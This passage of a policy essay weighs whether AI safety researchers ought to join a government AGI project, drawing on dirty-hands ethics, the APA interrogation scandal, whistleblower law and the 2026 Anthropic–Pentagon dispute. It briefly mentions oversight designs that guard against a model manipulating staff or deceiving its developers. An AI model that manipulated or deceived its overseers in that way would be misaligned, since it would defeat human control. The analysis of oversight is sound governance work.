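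People without a mandate can still get their hands dirty. Walzer accepted that this happens in private life, and Nick (2019) argues in *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies* that leaders share the burden with the many officials who help them. *Dirty Hands as a Weapon of the Weak* notes that the usual discussions still have an "aristocratic" or "heroic" flavour. A researcher in a large agency can wrong people much as a president can, but usually has less power to achieve anything that would justify the wrong.

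### Whether citizens share the blame

Some philosophers think that citizens of a democracy share the blame when their leaders do wrong for their sake. David Archard argues that the public authorises politicians to act on its behalf, and Dennis Thompson argues that politicians act with its consent. If these philosophers are right, a researcher on a project that Congress had approved could say that the public's hands were dirty too.

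Nick would limit this to citizens who voluntarily contribute to the decision or take part in the democratic process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that citizens authorise their leaders to break deep moral rules at all. Citizens disagree about what those rules are, and leaders who break them often also break the law or the promises that got them elected.

Secrecy makes consent even harder to establish. Citizens can agree in advance that a project should keep its technical designs secret, but they can't agree to a particular deception about its safety, because once they knew about it, it wouldn't deceive them. They could perhaps accept a general policy of deception, as they do with undercover policing, but it is hard to see why they would want one about whether a dangerous technology is safe.

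Concealing a wrong can also add a second one. Richard Bellamy has argued that politicians should cover their dirty hands with "clean gloves", so that citizens keep their faith in liberal democracy. In Thompson's phrase, politicians who do this have "doubly dirty hands", because they also prevent citizens from holding them to account. Nick gives the example of John Major, the British prime minister, whose secret contacts with the IRA, an Irish republican armed group, leaked in 1993. The contacts were part of an attempt to end the violence in Northern Ireland, and after the leak people could judge whether they were worth it. If a researcher kept quiet about a failed safety test, people might learn of it only after an accident.

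David Shugarman and Maureen Ramsay argue that dirty hands can never be democratic, partly because dirty methods undermine democracy more than they promote it. *In Defence of Democratic Dirty Hands* (Nick, 2019) rejects their arguments as general claims. But the worry about undermining democracy still applies to a project that politicians justify as protecting democracy from China, since misleading Congress about the project would itself damage democracy.

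### Claims of emergency in a race

Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether a country's enemies could also plead a supreme emergency. In a race to build AGI, they easily could. If an American researcher is justified in misleading Congress because China is close to AGI, the same reasoning justifies a Chinese researcher in misleading people at home because the United States is close too.

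Hall (2026), in *Seductions of Power*, questions the common view that leaders who refuse to dirty their hands are irresponsible. Politicians often claim that necessity forced them to do terrible things when it didn't. A responsible leader who knows this history will strongly resist advisers who insist that this time such an act really is necessary. Hall accepts that a real emergency could arise, but sees the resistance as evidence of responsibility. On this view, a researcher who refuses to join because they can't verify an emergency is acting responsibly rather than being squeamish.

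Hall also calls the theory of dirty hands seductive, because it portrays people who break moral rules as courageous public servants who ruin themselves for everyone else. Weber had warned that politicians may enjoy feeling that they hold the spokes of "the wheel of history". Hall adds that the desire for glory makes leaders bad judges of their own case. He is writing about senior politicians who use violence, but a recruiter could flatter a safety researcher similarly by saying that nobody else can keep the project safe. The researcher could hardly check that claim before joining.

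Suspicion can do harm too. Suppose officials claim an emergency ten times, and only two of the emergencies are real. A researcher who never believes them is wrong only twice. But if refusing to join in a real emergency does 100 times as much harm as joining in a false one, those two mistakes do 200 units of harm, whereas believing every claim would have done only eight. A researcher who fears human extinction may well reason this way.

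If wrongly refusing to join does 100 times as much harm as wrongly joining, the researcher should join even if only 2% of claims of an emergency are true. Officials who understood this could recruit researchers with very weak evidence. The calculation also assumes that joining in a false emergency does little harm. If joining would speed up a race and so make a real catastrophe more likely, the two mistakes could be equally harmful, and Hall's suspicion would be the better policy.

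### What a researcher who joins would owe

Walzer wrote that someone who was a politician and nothing else would pretend that his hands were clean. A researcher who has wronged people by joining shouldn't do the same, for instance by calling the job purely technical when they know officials are using their name.

Private remorse isn't enough either. Walzer distrusted Weber's ideal politician, a "suffering servant" who does terrible things with a heavy heart, because such a politician decides for himself how much to suffer. Walzer was more drawn to the Russian terrorists in a play by Albert Camus, who kill but accept execution for it. But he recognised that there is rarely anyone to punish a politician with dirty hands. A researcher's moving public account of how hard it was to join might also make the project look even more careful.

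Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels argue against punishing people for choices that were right on balance. Stephen de Wijze's concept of "tragic-remorse" is more useful to a researcher than a debate about penalties. People who feel it want to justify themselves to those affected and repair the harm as far as possible.

Making amends usually requires being open about the wrong, since people can't ask for redress of a wrong they don't know about. Before getting a clearance, the researcher can publish their view of the project's dangers. Afterwards, they can tell officials to stop citing them as proof of safety and, if that fails, inform a congressional committee that is allowed to hear it. If the law forbids even this, they might be unable for decades to make amends to the people they misled. A researcher who foresees this has a further reason not to join.

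How a researcher should make amends depends on what they did wrong. A researcher who broke a promise to critics to testify could introduce them to another expert and give them any unclassified notes. A researcher who let Congress vote under a false impression would have to help correct it while Congress could still change its decision, because a later apology would not be enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who plead necessity should try to change the circumstances that forced the choice on them, or the plea will seem insincere. A researcher who had to stay silent to keep the job could press for rules that would let later researchers speak.

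They should also be ready to leave once the wrong no longer serves its purpose. The same entry discusses leaders who inherit an unjust war and continue it for a time because stopping at once would do more harm. Their excuse lasts only while they are trying to end the war. By the same reasoning, a researcher who misled people to stop one dangerous training run could not cite that run to justify five more years of silence.

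### Whether refusing keeps hands clean

Walzer holds that a leader who refuses to order torture, even when it would probably stop a bomb from killing innocent people, fails in a duty to citizens but keeps clean hands. Nick (2019) calls this kind of view asymmetrical in *Can our Hands Stay Clean?* and defends a symmetrical view, on which anyone who faces a real dirty-hands choice will violate an important value whatever they do.

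If Nick is right, a researcher can't assume that refusing to join is innocent. But the same test applies to refusing as to joining, and it is often hard to say whom a refusal wrongs. Most researchers who turn down a post never promised to protect anyone by taking it.

A staff member who has found a dangerous fault wrongs the people the system endangers by resigning in the middle of a safety test without telling anyone. An outsider who knows of such a fault may also wrong them by keeping quiet, but can report it and still turn down the job.

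## Which terms of joining reduce the harm

A researcher may expect their work on a state AGI project to do good but their reputation to do harm by lending the project legitimacy. They could try to avoid that harm by joining quietly and getting the project to promise not to use their name in publicity. Newspaper readers can't draw conclusions from a job they never hear about, so this may work better than a disclaimer, which David Mermin thought could not cancel the endorsement implied by a missile-defence contract. Officials could still mention the researcher to a senator in a closed briefing, though, and the opposition to the project would still lose a critic.

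A project can also advertise its safety researchers without naming any of them. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists several safeguards: the models would run only in the cloud, the company would control the technical protections around them, and a contract would limit their use. OpenAI also promised to provide engineers to help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". It said the military could not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and offered its personnel's presence "for additional assurance".

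OpenAI didn't explain what these researchers could do if they saw a forbidden use, beyond saying that they would help improve the systems. They may do valuable work, but a reader who can't inspect a classified deployment may remember mainly that safety experts are watching it. An anonymous researcher contributes to that impression, although a famous one would contribute more. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a memo to Anthropic's staff in which Dario Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost its own Pentagon business.

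### A public statement of reasons

Researchers who can't keep their names out of the project's public record can try to change what people infer from them by publishing a statement, before they start, that joining doesn't mean they approve of the project. The statement would do the most good if they sent it to the congressional committees that fund the project, because legislators are unlikely to come across a personal essay.

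Some researchers would want to add a promise to resign publicly if the project became reckless, but this can backfire under secrecy rules. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that the project has become reckless, and that the researcher would certainly stay if it hadn't. If the observer thinks the researcher would resign publicly from a reckless project with probability 0.9, the researcher's continued silence raises the observer's estimate that the project is safe to 0.91 (0.5 / 0.55). But if secrecy rules have cut that probability to 0.1, the estimate should rise only to 0.53 (0.5 / 0.95). An observer who remembers the promise but not the secrecy rules will be far too reassured. The researcher should therefore say at the start that nobody should treat later silence as approval.

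A superior can undermine a researcher's statement by quoting only its most favorable sentence, or prevent it by making silence a condition of the offer. In the second case, the researcher at least learns before signing that they would have to stay silent.

### Authority to halt work

A researcher with the power to stop a dangerous training run can do more good inside the project, which counts against the last premise of the legitimation argument. Joining looks just as much like approval, but the project better deserves that approval.

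*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for letting staff halt training. It takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project. Under the plan, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately by telling one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and a board would decide whether to resume training.

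She would also set several checkpoints, for instance before the project used a new model internally or gave it access to more systems. At each one, the technical teams would have to show that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Researchers with doubts often can't prove that a model is dangerous, and under her plan they wouldn't need to.

These are only proposals, and managers could weaken them without abolishing them. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a project might fear sabotage by its own staff and describes an alternative in which staff could only request a pause. A manager could also move the riskiest work to a team that the researcher has no clearance to visit.

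The Manhattan Project illustrates the risk of accepting a post that carries prestige but little power. In 1945 the Interim Committee advised on the use of the atomic bomb, with help from a panel of four physicists. The physicists were not full members, and their advice was not binding. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, officials set up the panel partly to appease scientists who were worried about using the bomb first and about an arms race. A researcher who accepted a similar seat on an AGI project would help calm their own colleagues.

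### Psychologists in American interrogations

A power to stop the work can also fail because the person who holds it depends on the people they are checking. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA and the American military used psychologists in the interrogation of prisoners. Some advised or observed, and others took part directly. James Mitchell, a psychologist and CIA contractor, later described on television how he had waterboarded detainees.

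Defenders of the psychologists who observed interrogations argued that the observers kept the interrogations safe. Interrogators who get no answers may gradually become harsher, and a psychologist in the room could notice this and stop it. In 2005 an American Psychological Association (APA) task force settled on the phrase "safe, legal, ethical, and effective" for interrogations in which psychologists took part.

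In 2002 the Justice Department told the CIA that causing psychological harm was not torture if the interrogator hadn't intended severe mental pain. Interrogators could show that they lacked this intent by "consulting with experts ...", according to the *Independent Review Report to APA* (2015), an investigation led by the lawyer David Hoffman. A psychologist's advice could therefore protect an interrogator from prosecution without protecting the prisoner.

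In May 2005, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sent the CIA a memo, *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2005), that approved particular interrogation techniques as legal. The approval relied partly on medical and psychological staff who would watch the prisoners and could intervene. On paper, these staff had the authority that a safety researcher might demand. But health workers had also been present in March 2003, when interrogators waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed 183 times. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, one of these health workers described the method as a series of near drownings.

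The role could also change after someone accepts it. In 2002 the Army sent a psychiatrist and a psychologist to Guantánamo Bay, who expected to treat soldiers for stress. They ended up drafting a list of harsh methods for interrogators, the Senate Armed Services Committee found in 2008.

#### What Hoffman found

An APA rule stricter than the military's might have given these psychologists some independence from their employers, because they could have cited it when they objected to an order. The APA's board hired Hoffman's firm in November 2014 to find out why no such rule existed.

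Hoffman and colleagues concluded that APA officials, principally the ethics director, had colluded with Defense Department officials, largely to win the department's favour. They found that both groups wanted guidelines that "went no farther than" the department's own, according to a passage quoted by Courthouse News. Most of the task force's voting members worked for the military or intelligence agencies, and the ethics director largely drafted its report during a three-day meeting in June 2005. The APA's board adopted the report in an emergency session less than a week later. By then the press and the Red Cross had made detailed allegations of abuse.

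The APA had made things worse in 2002 by changing its ethics code to let psychologists whose ethical duties conflicted with the law follow "the requirements of the law, regulations, or other governing authority". According to PsychiatryOnline, the provision was meant for matters such as confidentiality and child custody. But once government lawyers had redefined torture, it could also excuse taking part in abuse. A contract that promises only that the project will obey the law gives a safety researcher similarly weak protection, particularly if the project's lawyers can interpret the law in secret.

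The APA changed its rules slowly. In 2008 its members voted to keep psychologists out of places that held prisoners in violation of international law, unless they worked for the prisoners or for an independent group protecting human rights. In 2010 the association amended the code so that nobody could use it to justify violating human rights, and in 2013 it withdrew the task force's report. After Hoffman reported in July 2015, four senior officials left, according to OUPblog. That August the APA's council voted 156 to 1, with seven abstentions, to bar psychologists from national security interrogations (Rhodes, 2015, *APA votes 156-1 to end psychologists' participation in interrogation*).

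Not everyone accepted Hoffman's account. Defenders of the task force called its critics' claims false and politically motivated, and the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report* collects the responses of the APA's military division. But the legal memos alone show how a safeguard can become an excuse, whatever the APA's officials intended. After an accident, an AGI project's managers could likewise point out that they had consulted safety experts, even if they had ignored the advice.

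### Reporting to someone outside the project

One military psychologist, Michael Gelles, did help to stop abuse. Unlike the others, he had the advantage of a separate chain of command, as chief psychologist of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service. When he objected to the methods at Guantánamo in late 2002, the service's director took the matter to the Navy's top lawyer, Alberto Mora. Mora kept pressing the Pentagon until Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld withdrew his approval of the harshest methods in January 2003.

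It was a partial victory. Pentagon lawyers wrote a new report that year, drawing on the Justice Department's memos, and the Pentagon again authorised methods that went beyond the Army's interrogation manual. Still, Gelles achieved more by going to an official whom the interrogators couldn't overrule than he could have by complaining to them.

Letting researchers report to Congress mainly weakens the premise that joining silences critics. They can't talk to a newspaper, but Congress can still learn what they know. Any reassurance legislators take from a researcher's presence is also more reliable, because they can ask what the researcher has reported instead of guessing from the staff list.

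Federal agencies already have inspectors general, who can demand documents, take complaints from whistleblowers and investigate dangers to public health and safety. The secretary of defense must send Congress the findings of the department's inspector general twice a year. The public can see them within 60 days, except for material that would endanger national security. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that these offices have the expertise to audit an AGI project, so she suggests a special inspector general for it, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

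She would also have Congress create the project's board. One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and can include no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must give that board access to its sites and answer its recommendations. It doesn't have to follow them, but the decisions of the board she proposes would be binding.

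A president could still undermine an outside office by replacing the person who runs it. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the Defense Department's. A board whose members served fixed terms would be somewhat harder to control, though a president could leave its seats empty.

For disagreements that don't justify going outside the project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends something like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions. A three-person panel reviews the complaint, ideally with experts from outside the complainant's chain of command, and the complainant can appeal. She would also let a representative speak for staff who wanted to stay anonymous. Using a representative would help in a large department, but if only four people understood a particular safety test, their manager could probably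 guess which of them had complained.

### A protected right to resign and speak

The right to resign and explain why would let researchers rejoin the project's opponents with information to share. It would also give managers a reason to listen to researchers before they resign. Rotblat had no such right and had to hide his reasons for leaving from his colleagues.

In 2013 the US Congress began a trial programme that protected employees of government contractors from retaliation for reporting "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and it made the programme permanent in 2016. A leaking reactor clearly qualifies, but a model that might deceive its developers in two years may not, because experts disagree about how likely that is. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She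 also notes that the US Office of Special Counsel calls it "untested" whether the law protects people who use an agency's internal dissent channel.

None of this gives researchers a right to tell the public. Whistleblower laws let staff take classified information to certain officials, such as inspectors general, but don't protect people who give it to reporters. The Supreme Court also held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, which could include a safety researcher's warnings to managers about dangerous models.

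A superior can also try to have the researcher's security clearance revoked, and a researcher who loses their clearance loses the job too. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that an employment tribunal could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Later rules forbid agencies to revoke clearances as retaliation, but enforcement depends mainly on reviewers inside the executive branch.

People who have left are not free to publish what they like either. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government didn't claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made him hand over everything he had earned from it because he had broken his agreement with the agency.

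Bills on AI whistleblowers would close only part of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, was written for people who work in the AI industry. A project run by a government agency would need separate provisions.

Before signing, a researcher could ask the project to agree in writing that a short resignation statement, such as "I am leaving because of a safety concern that I have reported to the Senate," would not be classified. The statement would reveal no technical secrets, but legislators would know whom to question, and officials could no longer pass the departure off as a family matter. If the project refused even this, the researcher would have good reason to doubt its other promises.

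### Conditions set by a group

A researcher who asks for these terms without others doing the same may lose the job to someone who asks for nothing. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon shows how hard a government can push back when a single party sets conditions.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that operate without human control.

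On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "veto power" over his department. He gave them three days to agree, or he would bar the company as a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps invoke a law that could force it to supply Claude without restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential, and said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept.

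On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. Late that night Sam Altman said the Pentagon had agreed to red lines similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026).

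Whether OpenAI had won the same limits is disputed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, a senior official said OpenAI and xAI had accepted a compromise that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI maintained that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's old one. But the contract language it published allows "all lawful purposes", and forbids its models to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. It also said autonomous weapons would need models running on the device itself, which its cloud-only agreement doesn't provide.

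Anthropic's refusal may have improved the terms on which OpenAI took the work. On 26 February Amodei publicly warned that the government could legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause to their agreement that forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans using purchased data. They also excluded intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless there was a new agreement. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles clear, and there is no direct evidence that Amodei's statement caused the change, but the new clause closes the gap he had described. Considering only whether OpenAI replaced Anthropic would miss this possible effect.

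#### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued under two laws and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She noted that Hegseth's deputy had kept negotiating after the ban, writing on 4 March that the two sides were "very close here". The government had also later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity.

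In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations. Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court probably would.

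Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked. A researcher who sets conditions for joining is in a similar position to a supplier. A court might stop the government from punishing the researcher, but it is unlikely to make the project hire them.

The limits were also weaker than the fight over them suggests. Lin found that they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and it could not see the military's prompts, so it would have learned of a violation only if somebody told it. Researchers negotiating with an AGI project should therefore ask who would check that it was keeping its promises.

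A serious objection applies to all such conditions. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military supplier should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations", because accountable officials should decide how the country fights. Voters haven't chosen safety researchers to make these decisions either. The objection is much weaker if Congress writes the power to halt work into law, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. Researchers could then ask for the legislation as a condition of joining, without claiming authority themselves.

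#### Why a group would do better

Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's concerns because other companies were available. If 30 of the 40 most qualified safety researchers published the same conditions and agreed to join only once the project had met them, officials would find it much harder to point to a less demanding candidate. This is the best answer to the argument that somebody worse will take the job. Shared conditions would also stop the project from hiring the moderate critics one at a time and making the rest look extreme.

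The group would still lend the project its members' names by joining, and more names than a researcher joining alone would. But observers would have better grounds for their confidence, because they could read the conditions and ask whether the project had met them. The group could require a law creating the board, or written permission to testify to named committees, since outsiders can check both. A demand for "strong safety practices" would accomplish little because it is too vague to check.

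Some cooperation across companies is possible even in a bitter dispute. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its rivals the same terms and opposed the ban on Anthropic. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But they gave up less by defending a competitor's right to refuse work than they would have by refusing it themselves.

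Once the members had joined, secrecy could stop them from acting as a group. A researcher in one section might not be allowed to learn whether the project was keeping a promise in another, or to tell former allies that it wasn't. The members would need somebody with access to the whole project, such as the board or an inspector general, to check that it was meeting their conditions. They should also set, before they start, a date for a public review, because it is much easier to insist on a deadline than to agree in secret on when to object.

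### A role as outside evaluator

Outside evaluators test the project's systems without joining its staff. They can do some of the safety work while keeping their own employer and much of their freedom to criticise, which weakens several steps of the legitimation argument. Officials may still cite the evaluation as proof of safety, but critics can dispute a published result more easily than the endorsement implied by a researcher's name on the staff list.

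Congress was considering a version of this at the end of 2026. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It also assumes that companies are building the dangerous systems. If the government built them, its evaluators would be checking their own employer, as the psychologists did. They would need to report to Congress or an independent board to avoid that conflict of interest.

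Military AI already has testing separate from its developer. According to Lin's ruling, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests. But the Pentagon wants to use the models, so it has a reason to pass them. An AGI project that tested its own systems would have an even stronger reason to pass them.

A secret project could defeat outside evaluation by controlling access. Evaluators would probably need clearances, which would again restrict what they could publish. Managers could show them last year's model, give them two days for a test that takes two months, or replace them after a critical report. Researchers who want to avoid most of these problems could work on ways to verify international agreements, for example by detecting secret training runs from a data centre's energy use. Hastings-Woodhouse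 would put that work outside the core project, under lighter security, because it reveals much less about the models.

An evaluator who works on the models should get permission in advance to disclose publicly at least whether they had the access and time they asked for. This needn't reveal anything about how the system works, and it would make it much harder for officials to present a two-day visit as proof that the system is safe.
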